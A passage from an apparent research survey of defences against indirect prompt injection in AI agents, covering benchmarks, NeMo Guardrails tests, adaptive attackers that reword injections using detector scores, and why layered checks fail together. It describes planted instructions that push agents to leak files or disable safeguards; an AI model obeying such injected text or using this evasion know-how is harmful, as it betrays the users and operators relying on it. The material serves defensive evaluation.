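The two checks are separate because an agent can both set the reminder and leak the file. Researchers therefore report utility with and without attacks. *IPIGuard* (2025), which tests another defence on AgentDojo, defines utility under attack as the share of attack cases in which the agent still solves the user's task.

Researchers can produce many test cases by pairing a few user tasks with a few attacker goals. Zhang and colleagues ran 949 such attacks against AgentSentry. Researchers can also vary the attacks' standard wording. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) uses three versions. One is written as a to-do item, another contains an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, and the third, which has the highest success rate, is presented as an important message.

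Every defence is tested on the same attacks, so results are comparable if the model and benchmark version match. But the wording of these attacks has been public since 2024, and a defence that recognizes it may still miss the same request in different words.

### INFUSE

AgentDojo gives the agent a separate function for each job. Many coding agents instead have a command line, which lets them do almost anything. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such agents, in which the agent runs one command at a time inside an isolated container.

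The benchmark combines 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and organizing files, with 56 attacks. The attacks are attempts to leak or tamper with data, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or bring in malicious software. The team planted malicious instructions in places such as files, file names, settings and program output, and ran each attack only on tasks that had a suitable place for it. With 19 models, this produced 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 of them without a defence.

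After each run, GPT-4o mini read the record and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. This criterion is broader than the usual definition of attack success because it includes agents that started the attacker's task but failed to complete it. Separate programs checked for concrete evidence, such as altered credentials. Without defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6% according to GPT-4o mini and 15.4% according to the programs.

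The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, but a cost limit cut its runs short, so its low rate isn't evidence of resistance. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of its attacked runs and completed the user's task in 94.3% of them, so a user who checked only that the task was done would miss many of the successful attacks.

The judge may also have undercounted the runs in which the agent complied. Three people labelled 219 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found that the agent had complied in 60 of them, and the judge missed 24 of those. The sample included many hard cases by design, so the error across the whole benchmark may be smaller.

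Nguyen and colleagues compared defences using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. They ran five smaller models, none among the strongest now available. The percentages are averages on this high-risk subset, so they are a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed in general.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Hardened instructions | Puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow nothing else, and repeats this after every command's output | 14.3% |
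| Delimiters | Marks where outside text begins and ends, and says what kind of text it is | 25.7% |
| Rewriting | Has the agent's own model rephrase outside text as neutral information | 41.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Classifies outside text and withholds what it flags | 43.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Classifies outside text and withholds what it flags | 44.0% |

The test did not include NeMo Guardrails or NVIDIA's own classifiers. The two guard models, from the makers of Qwen and Llama, are safety classifiers for chat, but the test used them to detect text that tries to override an assistant's instructions or inject malicious behaviour. Many of the attacks are requests for small changes, such as lowering a version number in a project file, and contain nothing that a chat filter would normally flag.

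The comparison may even favor the guard models. The team tested hardened instructions on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models, and in the full benchmark, attacks succeeded less often on the other three tasks. The guard models apparently ran on all ten, so they probably faced an easier set.

The best defence in the table is hardened instructions, which put warnings in the main model's own prompt and so aren't a guardrail. Warnings of this kind did not help GPT-3 in 2022, but newer models evidently respond to them much better, at least when the attacker hasn't written the attack to counter them. Utility rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 for GPT-4o mini but fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B, so a developer would have to test the wording on the model in use.

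Nguyen and colleagues also adapted the rules of Progent and CaMeL to shell commands. Neither version clearly reduced attack success on any of five models, and the Progent version raised it from 6.5% to 27.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Progent version also cut utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models tested for utility. Shi and colleagues reported much better results for Progent on AgentDojo, but the two findings are compatible because a command line is harder to restrict than a set of named functions. A rule that lets an agent edit project files for a task may also permit the attacker's edit. The CaMeL version also left out CaMeL's separate planning model and interpreter.

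Attacks succeeded less often against models that Meta had trained to resist injection than against the ordinary Llama models they were based on. The success rate was 11.5% for the smaller model, compared with 25.8% for its base model, and 7.8% for the larger one, compared with 29.6%.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. The team took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in its simple agent and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The team didn't replay attacks that had failed in the simple agent, so this figure isn't either product's overall attack success rate.

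### Language model filters around the tools

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests two filters, each a prompted language model that receives the user's task. Before a tool runs, the "Minimizer" removes unnecessary private data, such as the payroll file in the bookkeeper's case, from the call's arguments. The "Sanitizer" rewrites each tool result to remove any suspected injection and passes on the rest, much as AgentSentry does after an alarm.

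With GPT-4o as the agent, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

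The classifier stopped most attacks but also halved the agent's utility when there were no attacks. The Sanitizer preserved much more utility, probably because it can remove one passage and leave the information the agent needs. NeMo's rails can't rewrite tool results, so developers who want a Sanitizer alongside NeMo have to add it in the application's code.

The Sanitizer also reduced attack success from 56.1% to zero on τ-bench, a set of customer-service-style conversations to which the team had added attacks. On InjecAgent, which uses prewritten tool results, it cut attack success from 8.3% to 0.3%. On Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded, down from 68.8%, although the paper's abstract claims "perfect security" on all four benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute these remaining successes to the benchmark, which counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success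 even if the tool does something harmless.

The paper also reports that the Sanitizer raised no false alarms, but utility without attacks fell by about nine percentage points on AgentDojo. The team examined nine tasks that failed repeatedly and attributed seven of the failures to the agent. In the other two, the Sanitizer had removed information that the task required, so its false-alarm rate is low but not zero.

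### Flaws in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the near-perfect scores partly as a sign that the tests were too easy. They also found errors in how several benchmarks measure success.

In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaces information that the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete the task, however well it resisted the attack. Some checks are also too strict. One requires a colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. Correcting such cases raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% with no defence, which shows that earlier studies had blamed attacks for some failures caused by the test itself.

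A more serious problem is that Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them, then counts a call to one of them as a successful attack. When the team let GPT-4o choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. This casts doubt on other results from the benchmark. For example, Progent's large reduction in attack success may mostly show that it blocks tools the benchmark itself had added.

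The same benchmark measures utility by checking whether the agent called the expected tools, regardless of order or result. Llama 70B could get a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so a defence that withheld every tool result would look ideal.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend a corrected version of AgentDojo and advise against using the results of InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench in future evaluations. They also call for stronger attacks, because existing ones rely on fixed phrases and tags that a language model can easily spot.

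### Rules written for one environment

Fixed rules can also reduce the attack success rate to zero, especially when the people writing them know which actions the attacks will attempt. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested 169 attacks on the OpenClaw agent, using real email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that the researchers controlled. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, 27.2% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then added a pattern filter for incoming text and a policy that allows a tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. The policy included seven rules specific to this environment, such as restrictions on reading wallet credentials.

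After that, none of the attacks succeeded. But the rules targeted the kinds of attack in the benchmark, and attacks that the policy only sent for review were counted as failures, which assumes that the reviewer would refuse them. On 123 harmless tasks, the policy interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls (1%), which could have affected up to 7% of the tasks.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks. In its attacks, a support ticket or log may falsely claim that a manager has approved a change to the network. Without a defence, 82.5% of 240 attack attempts across three small models led to an unsafe action. Adding a second model that judged the action without seeing the planted text reduced this to 10%. Banning the tool for changing network settings reduced it to 5%, but also stopped every legitimate change.

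A rule that looked up each change in a separate approval system stopped all 240 attacks and allowed all the approved changes. The test's design partly guarantees this result, since a change counts as safe only if the approval system has approved it, and the attacker can't alter that system's records. Still, it shows the value of checking claims against a trusted record instead of judging whether the text sounds genuine. The bookkeeper's assistant could do the same by comparing an invoice's due date with the contract. Each test case ended after one tool call, so these results don't cover attacks that develop over several steps.

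### Tests of NeMo's rails

Most independent tests of NeMo Guardrails use prompts typed by a user. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025), for instance, used NeMo on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to screen attacks that a user spreads over several messages. In its default setup, NeMo judged each message without the rest of the conversation. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) used NeMo on GPT-4o mini to screen five collections of prompts. NeMo's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms into one number of at most 1, ranged from 0.64 to 0.99 across the collections.

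*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, tested an input rail adapted from NeMo Guardrails, which is easy to mistake for the product itself. The researchers, at IBM, took an example rail from NVIDIA's documentation, added instructions to its prompt and ran it on Vicuna-13B, an old open model. It appears in their tables as "Nemo Inspired Input Rail".

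Two papers used NeMo's self-check input rail on text closer to what an agent handles. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) put the toolkit in front of a model that analyses security logs. They adapted the rail's prompt to distinguish a log line that describes an attack from one that contains an attacker's instructions. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) used the rail with a custom prompt to judge whether an agent's proposed actions, such as shell commands, were safe. Neither paper states the NeMo version alongside its results.

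| Test | Rail | Model behind the rail | Text judged | Attacks or dangerous actions caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues | Modified copy of an input rail | Vicuna-13B | User prompts | 79.1% | About 50% |
| Koutidis and colleagues | Self-check input, adapted prompt | Phi-4, 14B | Log lines | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Yang | Self-check input, custom prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | Proposed actions | 100% | 96.2% |

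The 50% is calculated from Zizzo and colleagues' table, which gives a recall of 0.791 (the share of attacks caught) and a precision of 0.150 (the share of alarms that were correct). With 2,220 attacks and 19,870 harmless prompts, this means roughly 9,900 false alarms. Without the rail, Vicuna refused 61% of the attacks and, by the same calculation, about 7% of the harmless prompts, so the rail caught more attacks but also raised far more false alarms. One of the rail's rules forbids code, which may explain some of the false alarms.

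The log test gave a much better result, but on easier material. Its 1,000 harmless items were routine system logs, which contain far fewer requests than office email. The researchers took the 200 attacks, some of them disguised, from collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests and inserted them into log lines. This tests whether the rail detects text that doesn't belong in a log, but it is weaker evidence of whether the rail would catch a polite request to send a file.

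When Koutidis and colleagues had the same model classify the text without the rails, it caught only 25% of the attacks, so much of the improvement probably comes from the rail's more detailed prompt. The rails raised the median time per request from 0.3 to 14.1 seconds on a single Apple computer, because harmless text needed three model calls. First screening the text with a smaller model reduced the median to 0.18 seconds but also lowered detection to 58%.

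Yang, who developed a competing tool, attributes the 96.2% false-positive rate to NeMo's design as a chatbot filter and says that tuning wouldn't fix it. That explanation is doubtful, because the same DeepSeek model, with a short prompt and no NeMo, flagged only 7.5% of the safe actions and missed 2.3% of the dangerous ones. The difference could come from Yang's custom prompt or from unusable verdicts, which NeMo's self-checks can treat as blocks. Because the rail blocked almost everything, its 100% catch rate on dangerous actions isn't evidence that it can distinguish them from safe ones.

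False-positive rates for this type of rail range from 0.1% to 96.2%, including Maiorano's 16.2% on tutoring questions. Every test uses a different prompt, a different model behind the rail and different text for it to check, so no single figure can represent NeMo Guardrails as a whole.

### NeMo and hostile tool results

None of these tests measured how often attackers achieved their goal when an agent with NeMo's rails read hostile tool results. No published test of this kind has been found for any version of the toolkit. INFUSE, LivePI, NetInjectBench and the comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues all leave NeMo out.

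The log test comes closest, because attackers can write some of what appears in a log. But the application sends the log to the model as a user message, which NeMo's input rail checks, rather than as a tool message, which the rail would skip. The paper's separate live exercise, with 54 security alerts, examined limits on the agent's actions, not how well the rails detect injections.

Detection rates for user prompts can't predict how an agent with GuardrailsMiddleware would do on AgentDojo, where the attacks arrive in tool results. Attacks would probably succeed about as often as they would without a guardrail, except where an output rail happened to block the text accompanying a harmful call. IORails' newer checks on individual tool results could do better, but no published attack success rates were found for them or for GuardrailsMiddleware.

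A developer could get a first estimate by running the corrected AgentDojo with the same model once without rails, once with the middleware, and once with a check on every tool result.

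## Results against attackers who adapt

An attacker whose email fails can reword it and send it again. When researchers let attackers do this in 2025 and 2026, several defences that had stopped nearly every fixed attack failed most of the time.

### What the attacker knows, sees and spends

Suppose the supplier wants the payroll file, and a detector screens every email before the bookkeeper's assistant reads it. A supplier who knows nothing about the assistant can only write a request that might work on any agent, but one who knows which detector it uses can look for wording that the detector misses. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's classifier, so the supplier could test thousands of versions on their own computer before sending the first email.

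The supplier's progress also depends on what they see after each attempt. If the payroll file arrives, they know the email worked, but if nothing arrives, they can't tell whether the detector blocked the email, the model ignored it or the bookkeeper never asked about it. They would learn much more if they could see the detector's score. If a rewrite lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.70, they would know the change helped, even if the detector still blocked the email.

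Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who can inspect a model's parameters and internal calculations, those who see its output scores, and those who see only its final output. They also assume a large computing budget, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, rather than how much computing it takes to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker also knows the defence's design. He and colleagues use an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and the user's task as a stress test, but consider such an attacker unlikely in practice. A high success rate in this kind of test shows that someone can break the defence, but it doesn't predict how often real attacks will succeed.

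### Twelve defences under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, is the main study of attackers who adapt. It tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

The team used four kinds of attack: optimization based on a model's internal calculations, reinforcement learning (an attacking model improves by trial and error), automated search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the team chose the methods it thought most likely to work. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

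The table shows the results of the automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, and after each one it received the detector's verdict and confidence score.

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
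| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Repeating the user's request | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Google's Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Prompt Guard and Model Armor did little against the fixed attack either, so adaptation explains only part of their failure. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack and resisted the search best, but it nearly halved the agent's utility. The medians cover only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

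A model's resistance to fixed attacks was also a poor predictor of its resistance to adaptive ones. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without any defence, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. Adding Prompt Guard did not change that rate.

MELON, which reruns the agent on a neutral task, depends partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew its full design. DataSentinel's secret key also didn't help much. In text classification tests, the attacker got the application to do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

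Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable across the 12 defences, because the benchmarks and attack methods differ. The Protect AI row in their table excludes some attacks that the classifier made impossible by removing the data the attacker wanted. The team also left out CaMeL and similar designs, which plan before reading outside text. Those designs would have blocked most of the chosen attacks, though they suit fewer tasks.

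The human participants did better than the search. They could watch the agent's tool calls and try again, and they competed for $20,000 in prizes without being told which defences were running. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

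NeMo Guardrails was not among the 12 defences, and none of the later studies described below tested an agent that used its rails. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) found that altered attacks often evaded six detection systems, including NVIDIA's jailbreak detector.

### Attacks on the models themselves

The 2026 public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues tested models rather than guardrails. Its 464 participants made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. A supplier would rarely know that much, so the team treats the results as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

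Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but attacks still succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models resist those attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks saved from the competition work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Because the saved attacks are a fixed set, the Google DeepMind team had a group of AI agents develop new attacks on 100 scenarios, with all defences outside the model switched off. An attack succeeded if it caused a specific tool call unrelated to the user's task. Most of these calls were harmless, so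 the test measured whether a model ignores instructions in tool results, regardless of whether it recognizes danger.

Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker in these tests and also the most resistant target. Attacks on it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within the full 320. Attacks on three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded in 99% of scenarios. Weaker attacking models almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts.

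In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's external defences on. An attacker using GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. They did not run a matching test without those defences, so the result doesn't show how much the defences contributed.

### Web agents

Agents that browse the web face attackers who control part of a page, such as an advertisement. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, a different team from AgentSentry's, tested defences for such agents in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They used pop-ups that try to make the agent download a file, enter login details or grant a permission. An attack succeeded if the agent complied before the defence raised an alarm.

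The attacker had a description of each defence and at most ten rounds of feedback. It succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and against 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements.

That average says little about adaptation, because the fixed attack already succeeded about 90% of the time without a defence and most of the defences barely reduced it. The useful comparison is for defences that did reduce it:

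| Defence | Screenshots and page elements: fixed → adaptive | Screenshots only: fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which analyses the screenshot | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the agent's prompt | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |

The agent ran on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so stronger agents might resist more of these attacks. DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs with one type of agent and 5 of 60 with the other.

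Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on the attack pages. The retrained version stopped all of the original attacks but flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, up from about 1%. They don't report testing it against attacks adapted to evade it, so its perfect score applies only to fixed attacks.

### AttriGuard's test by its own developers

Among the guardrails that judge actions, AttriGuard, which reruns the agent with weakened outside text, has the best result against attackers who adapt. He et al. attacked it with a version of the search from *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacker had a description of the defence and could see which calls it blocked and some of its intermediate decisions. The attacker had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases.

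| Agent's model | Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PromptArmor, a language model that removes injected text | 0% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PIGuard | 0% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PromptArmor | 0% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign, a retrained version of the model | 1.6% | 24.6% |
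| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 0% | 9.8% |

Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini increased the success rate against MELON to 90.2% but left AttriGuard's unchanged.

The search did well against MELON, so it can break some defences. But it succeeded in only 24.6% of cases against Meta SecAlign, compared with 96% in the earlier study, so it may be weaker than the attack used there. The 6.6% also represents only four successes, so the true rate could be as high as about 16%. The developers also used a stronger rewriting setting than in their main tests, which lowered utility by about three percentage points in a separate experiment.

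All the successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. An agent may see that as useful research, so it makes the same call in the rerun. In the bookkeeper's case, AttriGuard would be more likely to stop the payroll email than a visit to the supplier's web page for "payment details". A benchmark with more goals of that kind would probably give a higher attack success rate.

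### Why extra layers disappoint

If one check can't stop an attacker, a developer may add a second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation: if checks fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two such checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

Checks that read the same text rarely fail independently, since a polite request can get past both a pattern filter and a trained classifier. For two checks with the same miss rate m, the share of attacks that both miss is:

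m² + φ × m(1 − m)

Here φ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checks miss exactly the same attacks.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven layers of jailbreak defence, in which the correlation between two layers' misses (φ) was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 measurable pairs. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, those values mean that both miss 3.7% to 7.8%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. At the upper end, the second check stops less than a quarter of the attacks that got past the first.

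The cause of the correlation is less clear. Most of it disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, so some attacks may be harder for every layer to stop. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.62 between the results of two runs of the same attack on an undefended model. A high φ therefore doesn't prove that two safeguards share a flaw, though the attacks still get past both.

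The 10% miss rate also describes only the attacks it was measured on, and an adaptive attacker looks for others. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one safety model cut an attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the budget still succeeded 19% of the time. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got through combinations of guardrails, but they don't give separate success rates for these.

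A second check also adds false alarms. It is more useful if it examines something the first does not, such as whether the recipient is on a list of allowed addresses, because an attacker can't add an address to that list by rewording the email.

### Repeated attempts

Even if two layers did reduce the chance of success to 1%, an attacker could keep trying. The formula for repeated false alarms also gives the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, where p is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

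1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With the 3.7% miss rate from the correlated example, it is about 98%. Keeping the total risk over 100 attempts at 1% would require a success rate of about 1 in 10,000 per attempt.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. If participants in the public competition had spread their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 evenly across the 37 scenarios, each scenario would have received about 320. At a uniform 0.5% success rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 scenarios. Attacks actually succeeded in 13, probably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

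An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. From that rate, the formula predicts failure in about 26% within 320 attempts, but the actual figure was 34%. Some of that difference may be chance, since there were only 100 scenarios.

### What detectors and secrecy still contribute

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks. Results on fixed attacks support this, since an unskilled attacker is likely to copy a known attack. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four types of fixed attack succeeded 16.9% of the time on average without a defence. Prompt Guard reduced this to 9.6%, Protect AI's classifier to 3.6% and PIGuard to 0.9%. However, the detectors also reduced utility without attacks from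 57.6% to between 33% and 40%.

Some models resist these attacks on their own, so a detector adds little. Unskilled attackers can also copy more effective attacks made by others. In the public competition, attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The web pages that Zhang and colleagues adapted to one agent also worked on two others, with average success rates between 84% and 95%.

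Indirect evidence supports rate limits, which restrict how often someone can try. Attack success against Gemini 4 Argon more than doubled between 150 and 320 attempts, so a limit of 150 would have prevented many of the successful attacks. The limit would have to be far stricter for older or weaker systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the median successful search on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed between 14 and 46 attempts, depending on the defence. A limit on the live agent also can't stop the supplier from testing attacks against a downloaded detector, or from emailing a hundred companies once each.

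*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on attackers who can't see scores. Its attacker didn't know which defence was running, saw only whether an attack had succeeded and had six rounds to improve it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28% against PIGuard and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's classifier. The final rates are far below the 71% and 90% that Nasr and colleagues measured when the attacker received scores. The two studies also used different models, tasks and budgets, so hidden scores may explain only part of the gap.

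The wording of the user's request made a large difference in the same tests. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user had specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions an outside text contained. Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, did better, with an overall attack success rate of 7.7%. Ma and colleagues found that its rate stayed at or below 11% for every type of task.

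Two controlled comparisons suggest that secrecy helps but isn't enough. Kurakin and colleagues varied whether the attacker could read the target model's reasoning. Against a mid-strength attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 92% of attacks when its reasoning was visible and 100% when it was hidden. The much weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted only 9% and 11%, respectively. Similarly, 76% of attacks on MELON succeeded even when the attacker knew nothing about its design.

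In NeMo Guardrails, IORails returns a uniform refusal that hides any score, but a user can still tell that the message was blocked. The "reject" setting of "injection detection" also lists the rules that matched. A developer who expects hostile users should replace that list with a generic refusal and keep the details in the log.
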